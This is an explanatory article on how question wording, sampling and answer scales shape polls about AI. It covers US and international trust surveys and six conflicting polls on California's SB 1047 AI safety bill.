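In 1941, for example, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same in practice, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found a similar gap.

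Schuman and Presser also found that when they offered a middle answer, many more people chose it, often 10 to 20 percentage points more, but the balance between the other two answers usually stayed about the same. If that held for Pew's question, removing "equally" would have produced about 82% concerned and 16% excited. To get a near tie like Ipsos', almost everyone in the middle would have had to choose "excited". So the middle answer probably isn't why Pew's result looks so much more negative.

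The agree-disagree format may matter more, because of yea-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist at Stanford, later reviewed ten studies that compared statements with their opposites. On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

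Ipsos' statement favors AI, so yea-saying would have raised the 42%. If Ipsos had instead asked whether AI products have more drawbacks than benefits, and Krosnick's average gap of ten points applied, only about 32% would have sided with AI by disagreeing, which is closer to Pew's picture. The studies behind that average are old and mostly about other subjects, so ten points is only a rough guide. Yea-saying would also have raised both the share who said they were nervous and the share who said they were excited, so the gap between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

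### What people had in mind

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from Second Raven, a newsletter that examines polls, looks at what people had in mind when they answered the Ipsos question. On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put Ipsos' statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. Only 36% had considered any effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance.

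Among people who weighed only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among those who considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven overstates the contrast when it says the two groups gave "nearly opposite answers". The second group contained only about 180 people, and the margin of error on its eight-point gap is about 12 points, so it may have been evenly split. But the difference in agreement between the groups, 62% versus 31%, is much too large to be due to chance.

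Thinking about society didn't necessarily turn people against AI. Second Raven didn't randomly assign people to think about themselves or about society. It also asked for their reasons after they had answered, so people who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify their answer.

The sample may also have been unusual. Overall, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed. This is far more favorable to AI than Ipsos' result, though Second Raven calls it "familiar". Perhaps people who dislike AI were less willing to be interviewed by an AI.

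In February 2026, Pew asked the same people about AI's impact on society and on them personally, which makes for a better comparison. Gottfried and colleagues report that 16% expected the impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive and 40% negative. For the personal impact, the figures were 23% and 31%. Negative answers led by 24 points for society and by 8 points for people's own lives, a difference of 16 points. On the same measure, Second Raven's two groups were 60 points apart. The questions differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Second Raven's gap came from differences between the two groups of people.

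Pew also asked people, in an open question, for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or driverless cars. Another 16% gave answers that didn't fit any of Pew's categories. So when a pollster asks about "AI", no single type of AI comes to mind first for even a third of Americans.

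People judge different uses of AI very differently, so it matters which use they picture. When Pew Research Center asked half its sample in 2025 about the role AI should play, 74% wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, but 66% wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

People who stress AI's benefits also tend to be thinking of different things than those who stress its risks. When Pew asked people who rated the benefits as high for their main reason, 41% said AI would make people more efficient. Among those who rated the risks as high, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Only 9% of this group mentioned job losses, the social concern that came up most often in Second Raven's interviews.

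Pollsters can define AI for respondents, but their definitions don't always match what people picture. For example, two surveys defined AI without mentioning chatbots. Pew's 2025 survey described it as designed to learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, and Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described it as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence.

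### Experiments on the language of AI

Replacing the word "AI" with another term may change survey answers less than one would expect. In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked random groups whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average answer was 1.49 for AI, 1.40 for robots and 1.46 for both together. Chance could easily explain differences this small.

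That experiment was a fairly weak test, because about 82% of people agreed that the technology needed careful management, and few would disagree whatever it was called. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that the term did affect what people thought it covered. They showed random groups the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten technologies used it. The answers varied with the term for nine of the ten, including Google Search and industrial robots.

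Some critics worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about it. One version of the articles said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while another said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

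Hou and colleagues analyzed answers from 815 people who had passed a reading test. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views on subjects such as job losses and human control of AI. But a separate group, who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, changed their views substantially, so the articles' content mattered more than whether they described AI in human terms. The researchers tested only one reading session, so describing AI this way could still have an effect over months or years.

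### The same spread inside one poll

A single pollster can also get very different results from one survey. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* is a slide deck from March 2026 by a polling firm that works for Democrats. One slide gives the results of four questions, with a source line that cites a January survey of 8,559 people from online panels:

| Question (shortened) | Favorable | Unfavorable |
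|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the future development of AI | Optimistic: 44% | Pessimistic: 41% |
| Feelings about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole | Optimistic: 18% | Pessimistic: 39% |
| The pace at which AI is advancing | Right pace: 26%; too slow: 2% | Too fast: 57% |
| The effect on people if AI became more intelligent than humans | Mostly beneficial: 17% | Mostly harmful: 69% |

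The first two questions sound similar, but optimism was 26 points lower in the second, while pessimism hardly changed. One reason may be that the second question mentioned society. Another is that 29% answered "not sure" to it, while the slide shows no such answer for the first. Some of the 44% who were optimistic in the first may have been only mildly hopeful, and would have chosen "not sure" if Blue Rose had offered it.

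The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticized the deck soon afterward. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accuses Blue Rose of burying the 44% to 41% result, which it says reflects "actual public sentiment", and leading with the 69%, which it dismisses as a "science-fiction hypothetical".

These two complaints are weak. Both results appear on the same slide, under a title that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and the deck's opening summary doesn't mention the 69%. ITIF itself leaves out the finding that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, which is at least as relevant to public sentiment. The question about AI more intelligent than humans is hypothetical, but several leading AI companies say they are trying to build such systems. The 69% is a reasonable measure of how people react to that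 prospect, though not of how they feel about the AI they use now.

ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed respondents by describing the economy as rigged before measuring their views. But Blue Rose asked whether America was rigged for the elite in a December 2025 survey, and asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March 2026. ITIF seems to have mistaken the order of the slides for the order of the questions. Earlier questions in the January and March surveys could still have influenced people's answers, but the deck doesn't include the full questionnaires.

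ITIF has a better case against another Blue Rose question, which it says assumes a conflict between workers and technology companies. The question asked whether the government should put more priority on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits companies' profits, or on encouraging companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%.

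Both of Blue Rose's options state a drawback, so people couldn't simply choose something that sounded good, but the drawbacks are unequal. Most people would presumably mind job losses more than lower profits for technology companies. Blue Rose could test how much this matters with a split-ballot experiment, for example by telling half the sample that helping workers would mean higher taxes for everyone and seeing how far the 58% fell.

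ITIF is right that the deck has a partisan purpose. It ends with tests of which videos increase support for Democrats, and includes a sample script with the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. A partisan pollster may choose questions that suit its side, but it also needs accurate answers, because a campaign that misreads voters hurts itself. Blue Rose also published results that don't help its argument, such as that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance.

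Pew's random panel supports at least one of Blue Rose's findings. In February 2026, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, compared with 57% and 2% in Blue Rose's survey. However, Blue Rose summarized its result carelessly. On its opening slide, it wrote that 57% think "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up", apparently referring to the same 57%, but the question was about the pace of AI.

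Another pair of results suggests that mentioning AI can create concern. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research found that 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned when the question didn't mention a cause. The second figure ought to be at least as high as the first, because anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported a similar result in 1993, when people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause. A specific danger is easier to imagine, so people can report more worry when asked about one than when asked about every danger at once.

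## International surveys of trust in AI

News reports often say that people in China and India trust AI while Americans and Europeans don't. The figures usually come from a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the public relations firm Edelman's annual Trust Barometer, or Ipsos' AI Monitor. The broad pattern is probably real, but the size of the gaps and much of the ranking of the countries in between depend on who was sampled, what they took "trust" to mean and how they used the answer scales.

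### Three surveys and three questions

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The 46% it counts as willing to trust AI includes everyone who answered "somewhat willing" or higher. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* said that more than half of people globally were unwilling to trust AI, but 35% were unwilling and another 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. "Globally" is also loose, because each country supplied about 1,000 people, so Latvia counts for as much as India.

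Edelman asks "How much do you trust each of these technologies?" on a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust (Edelman, 2024). Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports trust in AI at 49% across all countries surveyed, 72% in China and 32% in the United States.

In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Americans split almost evenly on that statement in the 2025 survey, which didn't include China. Ipsos also asks whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that an average of 54% do, with Singapore highest among the countries it names and the United States last.

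| Survey | Sample | What counts as trust | Overall | Some countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, Nov. 2024–Jan. 2025 (Gillespie and colleagues) | 47 countries, Dynata online panels | At least "somewhat willing" to trust AI | 46% | Nigeria 79%, India 76%, China 68%, US 41%, Germany 32%, Japan 28%, Finland 25% |
| Edelman Trust Barometer, 2025 | 28 countries, online | Top four of nine points | 49% | China 72%, US 32% |
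| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 30 countries, mostly online | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly | 54% | Singapore 81%, Indonesia 76%, US 31% |

The United States comes last in the Ipsos ranking but 27th of 47 countries in Gillespie and colleagues' study, ahead of Canada, France and Germany. In the latter, eleven other countries are within four points of the United States. The margin of error on a difference between two samples of this size is about 4.3 points, so chance alone could move the United States several places.

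Edelman's figure for China has been unstable. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* reports that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI in October 2025, up nine points from November 2023, which implies about 78% then. A survey in between found 72%. A drop of six points followed by a rise of fifteen is too large to be due to chance. Opinion may really have shifted, perhaps because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a celebrated AI model in January 2025, but a change in who answered could have had the same effect.

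### What people are trusting

A person can trust AI to be accurate without trusting the companies that sell it, the government that regulates it or their own judgment about when to rely on it. Gillespie and colleagues measured some of these separately. Across the 47 countries, 65% thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, and 52% thought they were safe and ethical. In Finland, half thought AI provided a helpful service and a third thought it was safe and secure.

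Trust also depends on what the AI is used for. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion. Of those asked about healthcare, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% of those asked about hiring and promotion. The headline figure of 46% is an average across all four groups.

Morning Consult, a polling company, measures a different kind of trust. It asks people whether they trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Trust in a company may differ sharply from trust in its product. In 2025, Edelman found that 76% of people trusted the technology sector and 49% trusted AI.

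Trusting AI is also different from welcoming more of it. In Edelman (2025), a five-country poll from the same month as the 87% trust figure for China, only 54% of Chinese respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI, while 10% rejected it. Among Americans, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. The gap between the countries is large on either question, but the trust figure suggests far more enthusiasm in China than the 54% does.

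Answers about AI may partly reflect how trusting people are in general. Edelman (2026) publishes an index of trust in business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations, in which China scores 80, India 74, the United States 47, Germany 44 and Japan 38. The index includes no questions about AI, but in the 24 countries that also appear in Gillespie and colleagues' study, higher scores tend to go with higher average trust in AI. The correlation is 0.81 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

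One explanation is that people who trust their institutions expect those institutions to keep AI under control. Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. But the correlation would also be high if both surveys reached unusually satisfied people in the same countries, or if people in those countries tended to choose higher numbers. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because in its survey optimism about government use of AI was more closely related to trust in public institutions among individuals than among countries.

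### Who answers an online survey in India

Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each country's population by age, sex and region, with some exceptions, but not by education. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, compared with probably between a tenth and a sixth of all Indian adults. The figure was 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China. All four countries are at the top of the trust ranking, and respondents with degrees trusted AI more than those without.

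Pollsters themselves warn that their samples in some countries do not represent the whole population, but news reports seldom repeat these warnings. Gillespie and colleagues write that online respondents in emerging economies are commonly "better educated, as well as more urban, younger, and affluent" than the general population. Ipsos advises readers to treat its results for countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as the views of the "more 'connected' segment" of the population. In India, Ipsos interviews most of its respondents face to face, but only in towns and cities.

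Gillespie and colleagues checked whether education explained the ranking by comparing countries again after adjusting for age and education, and the pattern held. This is useful evidence, but only 13% of the roughly 1,000 Indian respondents, or about 130 people, had no degree. The adjustment can correct for having too many graduates, but it can't make those 130 people representative of Indians who have never used the internet, because they had all joined an online panel.

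A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share s of Indian adults resembles the sample, in which 76% trust AI, and that a share t of everyone else does. The national figure is then

0.76s + t(1 − s)

If half of Indian adults resemble the sample, trust among the other half would have to be as low as 6% to bring India down to the American 41%. If only a fifth resemble it, trust among the rest would have to be 32%. The first seems very unlikely, but the second is quite possible, especially since many people unlike those sampled may have no opinion about AI. India's lead over the United States could therefore be much smaller than 35 points.

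### Whether people use the scale in the same way

Even with perfect samples, a five out of seven in India may not mean the same as a five out of seven in Germany. Researchers call the condition that it does measurement invariance: the question means the same thing, and people use its answer scale the same way, in every group compared. They often test it with a model in which

answer = a + b × trust

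where "trust" is a person's real level of trust, b is how strongly their answers respond to it, and a is the starting point of the scale. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare what goes along with trust in each. To compare the countries' averages, they also need a to be the same. If two countries have a real level of 4 and b is 1 in both, but a is 0 in one and 0.8 in the other, the survey will report averages of 4.0 and 4.8. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, that is about the distance between the United States (3.8) and South Africa (4.6).

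There is evidence that people in different countries use response scales differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen and colleagues reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, while the Americans chose the extremes more often, although the differences were small. The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content also varies between countries, so it would raise agreement with Ipsos' statement about benefits more in some places than in others.

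Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators put the survey into each language and separate translators put it back into English to check for changes in meaning. They also report that the questions within each of their measures gave consistent results. But they do not report a test of measurement invariance, and consistent results can't replace one. If everyone in a country marked every trust question one point too high, the answers would be just as consistent.

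An invariance test compares several questions on the same subject, so it can detect one whose answers don't fit with the rest in a particular country, for example because the translation of "rely" sounds reckless. But it can't distinguish a country where people trust AI more from one where people add a point to every answer.

A general preference for high numbers doesn't explain why India and China look favorable to AI, at least on a rough check. Such a preference would raise ratings of AI's risks as well as its benefits. Gillespie and colleagues also asked people to rate both on five-point scales. Indians rated the benefits at 4.0 on average and Americans at 3.1, but both rated the risks at 3.4. Chinese respondents rated the benefits at 3.7 and the risks at 3.1.

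Japan's low reported trust in AI may partly reflect a habit of avoiding high numbers in surveys. Japanese respondents gave low ratings to both benefits and risks, 3.1 each, which is consistent with such a habit. Subtracting risks from benefits removes any habit that shifts both answers equally. On that measure Japan scores 0.0 and the United States −0.3, although Japan is 13 points below the United States in willingness to trust AI.

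### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are a more direct way to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate a short description of an imaginary person on the same scale they use for themselves. Because the description is identical everywhere, differences in its ratings reflect how people use the scale.

A survey on AI might describe Ben, who checks every answer from a chatbot against another source before using it, and Ana, who buys the medicine a chatbot recommends without checking. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much Ben, Ana and they themselves trust AI. Suppose that two countries give these average ratings:

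| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who always checks | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Ana, who never checks | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Respondents themselves | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Position between Ben and Ana | 50% | 80% |

In the raw answers, trust in AI is higher in country A, but people there also give Ben and Ana higher ratings. They place themselves halfway between the two, since (5.0 − 4.0)/(6.0 − 4.0) is 0.5, while people in country B place themselves 80% of the way toward Ana, since (4.5 − 2.5)/(5.0 − 2.5) is 0.8. After the correction, trust in AI is higher in country B. This example uses averages for brevity, but researchers usually compare each person's rating of themselves with that same person's ratings of the vignettes.

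Gary King and colleagues introduced the vignette method in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in their government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexicans did, even though Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. When the researchers compared the answers with the vignettes, the order reversed. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the vignette character with the least say.

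The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard as the characters and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. The second assumption would be hard to guarantee for AI. Buying medicine on a chatbot's advice may seem reckless to someone with a family doctor and sensible to someone two hours from a clinic. Vignettes also don't correct for a sample with too many graduates. Still, a few vignettes would take a respondent only a minute or two, and none of the three international surveys uses them.

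### Saying one trusts AI and relying on it

What people say about their willingness to rely on AI can differ from what they would actually do, a problem known as hypothetical bias. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and how often people said they used AI, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variance in reported use (0.48 squared). This is weak evidence of whether people rely on AI advice, because someone may use a chatbot every day and check everything it produces, and people may misreport their use.

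Use of AI can rise while trust in it falls. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. In the United States, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9 out of 7, while use at work rose from 37% to 66%. Within each year, people who trusted AI more may well have used it more. But employers, convenience and better products also affect how much people use AI, so a fall in trust does not reliably predict a fall in use.

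People also seem to rely on AI more than they say they are willing to. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Experiments can observe reliance directly. In Maier and colleagues' donation study, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones but showed no clear difference in what they gave. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested AI systems that helped people make decisions and explained their recommendations in different ways. How much participants said they trusted a system did not predict how well they performed with it. Performance is not a pure measure of reliance, though, because performing well requires rejecting bad advice as well as following good advice. International surveys would need a similar task in each country before anyone could say that Indians rely on AI more than Germans do when given the same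 advice.

### Which comparisons hold up

Surveys with random samples offer the best check on the online rankings. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and Pew surveyed people by telephone, face to face or online, depending on the country. Pew asked about concern and excitement instead of trust, so the levels aren't comparable, but people in countries with more trust in AI should usually be less concerned about it.

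The table sets Gillespie and colleagues' results beside those of Pew Research Center (2025):

| Country | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | Benefits minus risks (the same) | More excited (Pew) | More concerned (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | +0.9 | 20% | 24% |
| India | 76% | +0.6 | 16% | 19% |
| China | 68% | +0.6 | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| Brazil | 55% | +0.5 | 10% | 48% |
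| South Korea | 44% | +0.1 | 22% | 16% |
| United States | 41% | −0.3 | 10% | 50% |
| Germany | 32% | −0.1 | 17% | 29% |
| Japan | 28% | 0.0 | 16% | 28% |

Across the 23 countries that appear in both surveys, the correlation between average trust and the share of people more concerned than excited is −0.39. Concern tends to be lower where trust is higher, as expected, but the relationship is weak. Without India and Nigeria, the correlation shrinks to −0.12, so a country's trust ranking barely predicts its level of concern among the other 21.

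Pew's interviews partly support the contrast between India and the United States. Indians were much less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI, but only 16% were mainly excited, and 26% gave no answer, compared with 1% of Americans. These results suggest that few Indians are alarmed and many have no view, rather than the widespread enthusiasm suggested by an online panel of graduates. Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Some of those Indians must have given no answer about AI itself, so the 89% probably reflects confidence in the government more than any opinion of its AI policy.

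China's position is harder to check because Pew did not survey it. The best random-sample evidence is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts by telephone and face to face for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2019 it asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China 59% said mostly help and 9% said mostly harm. In North America 47% said mostly harm, as did 43% in Europe. The poll predates ChatGPT, but it shows that online panels alone do not explain the gap between China and the West.

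Fear may still inflate some Chinese answers. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues reported that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the researchers used a more anonymous method. Questions about a technology are less sensitive than questions about the Party, so the effect on trust in AI is probably smaller, but it could be large for questions about whether the government regulates AI well.

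Emerging economies are not uniformly favorable to AI. Latin America was the most pessimistic region in the 2019 World Risk Poll, with 49% expecting mostly harm, and Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey. The online samples were not necessarily wrong about Brazil, since people can both worry about AI and trust it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 75% of Brazilians felt worried about AI, even though 55% were willing to trust it.

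The surveys also do not support treating the United States and Europe as one skeptical bloc. People in Germany and Japan are less willing than Americans to say they trust AI, but they are also much less likely to be mainly concerned about it. People in China and India are very probably less worried about AI than Americans are. Whether people in Germany, Japan or Brazil are more favorable toward AI than Americans depends on the question asked.

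## Six polls on one California AI safety bill

International surveys differ in language, sampling and culture as well as in their questions, so it is hard to tell how much the wording matters. Its effect is easier to see in six polls of California voters about the same state bill, conducted between May and September 2024. Support ranged from 28% to 77%.

Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would have applied only to companies that spent more than $100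 million on a model (Fortune, 2024). The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Most of the polls came from organizations that had taken a side in the debate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, officially backed the bill. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for stricter regulation and uses polls to argue for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, opposed the bill. AIPI wrote the questions for the last poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill.

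| Sponsor | Interviews in 2024 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters from the voter file, by phone and online | 77% support |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 people on web panels | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters online | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters online | 28% support, 46% oppose |
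| AIPI | August | Statewide | 70% support |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters on web panels | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Chance can't explain the 49-point spread. The published margins of error for the highest and lowest results are 3.5 and 3.1 points, so the margin on the difference between them is about 4.7. Opinion didn't have time to change either. Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll, whose interviews began four days after AIPI's second poll ended.

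Differences between the samples probably don't explain it either. In September another of the bill's backers, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned a national poll that described the bill in almost the same words as the May poll. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that 78% of 1,136 registered voters supported the bill. That is close to the May result, although the May poll sampled from California's voter file and the September poll used a national opt-in panel.

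### What each question told people

The table compares four of the descriptions. AIPI's third poll opened with the same sentence as its first.

| | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | AIPI, July | Chamber, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests before release, and "reasonable safeguards" | Requires safety tests; creates liability for catastrophic harm | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; imposes large fines | Requires safety protocols and audits; creates a state board; allows civil suits |
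| Whom it covers | "California companies" building the most powerful systems | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| Case for | Risks to banks and the power grid; biological weapons | Cyberattacks; biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks; biological weapons |
| Case against | None | Red tape; companies leaving; harm to small developers | Companies, investment and jobs leaving | Power concentrated in fewer companies; harm to open-source AI |
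| Took neither side | Summary gives only support | 22% "not sure" | 26% "neutral" | 13% |

All four descriptions left things out, but the Chamber's was also misleading. It warned that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't follow "orders from state bureaucrats" (full wording in Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The bill would have covered only companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one, and small startups don't spend that much. The Chamber also didn't mention safety tests or the disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

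The Chamber also primed people just before asking about the bill. It told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, when the state had about 18 million payroll jobs, and then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry.

The mention of a new agency probably reduced support for the bill less. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which reproduces AIPI's July questionnaire, shows that 53% supported a new state division to oversee compliance with the safety rules and 13% opposed it.

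The May description, printed in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), was closer to the bill but gave only reasons to support it. It also referred wrongly to "California companies", since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. AIPI's July question gave both sides, though one argument it attributed to opponents, that supporters were "fear mongering", was more an insult than a reason. None of the four descriptions included the objection Newsom gave when he vetoed the bill.

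### How the sponsors defended their wording

A Chamber spokesperson told The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, that the poll question came directly from the language of the bill, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but that doesn't justify telling people they would fall on small startups. Wiener called the question a "push poll" about "a made-up bill". The Chamber's poll was a real survey with a loaded question, whereas a push poll is strictly a campaign tactic that spreads damaging claims to large numbers of voters under the pretense of a survey.

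AIPI said in its defense that respondents had heard arguments from both sides. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the group's question was "much fairer" than the Chamber's, but acknowledged that AIPI's choice of arguments was debatable.

David Binder Research didn't explain why it left out the case against the bill, but it printed the description beside the result so that readers could judge it. It also reported that support rose from 77% to 82% when people learned more about the bill's main provisions. The increase is weak evidence that support was solid, because these people still hadn't heard the opponents' arguments.

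### Opinions formed while reading

Most voters don't follow state bills on AI safety, and the published questions from the Chamber's poll and AIPI's July poll don't include one on whether people had heard of the bill. Anyone who hadn't knew only what was in the question, so their answer was a reaction to that description.

If the May and August samples were comparable, at least 49% of likely voters would have supported the bill after reading one poll's description but not after reading the other's. So at most about half can have had an opinion firm enough not to depend on the description.

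AIPI's July respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile with settled opinions. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% said their legislators should vote for it, and the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. It reported no "not sure" answers, and nearly everyone picked one of the three, with 60% choosing "just right". So more than a third of respondents were unsure how legislators should vote on the bill but did judge whether it was strict enough.

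Leaving out a "not sure" option can also raise the headline figure for support. When YouGov asked whether people supported the bill, 78% did, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. When it asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no third answer, 80% said sign and 20% said reject. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the higher figure, although the bill's lead was smaller on that question, at 60 points rather than 66.

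AIPI's results of 59%, 65% and 70% are weak evidence that voters warmed to the bill as they learned about it. The rise from 59% to 65% is within the margin of error, and opposition rose by five points at the same time, so the lead hardly moved. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* shows that support for four separate provisions also rose by 9 or 10 points each between July and August. Such an even rise looks more like the effect of a sample with fewer undecided people than of voters studying the bill.

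Reactions to a description are still useful because they suggest how voters might respond if that were the only account they heard, which is why campaigns test their messages this way. But they don't show what voters already want, so Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, overstated the August result when he called it an "undeniable public mandate". The headline of AIPI's July release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, is also too strong, since people could answer only "support", "oppose" or "not sure", with no option for strong support.

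### The poll written by both sides

The September poll was meant to end the argument about wording. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* says that Colson and Ball developed the questions together. This is a good method because people who helped write the questions can't easily blame the wording for the result. It also costs little more than an ordinary poll.

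The bill led by 62% to 25% in the poll whose wording a critic had helped to write. That 37-point lead was close to the leads of 39 and 40 points in AIPI's first two polls, so AIPI's own wording probably hadn't created them. The Chamber's result seems to reflect how its poll described the bill, rather than opposition that AIPI had missed.

It is less clear how large the majority would have been after a real debate. When the pollsters gave people a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side and added arguments about innovation and startups, the split was 48% to 33%. Supporters' lead had fallen to 15 points, from 37 when people were asked whether they supported the bill. Some of the drop may be due to the change in question, but it is consistent with many opinions being loosely held. Supporters still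 led when people heard the startup argument alongside the case for the bill, whereas opponents led by 18 points in the Chamber's poll, where people heard only one side.

Ball was also only one critic, and another might have chosen arguments that persuaded more voters. The main question used his concern about open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) but left out the Chamber's warnings about jobs and fines.

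The joint poll also used online panels, and agreeing on the wording doesn't fix a bad sample. Bogus respondents are a minor concern at this level of support, but an unrepresentative mix of honest respondents could matter more.

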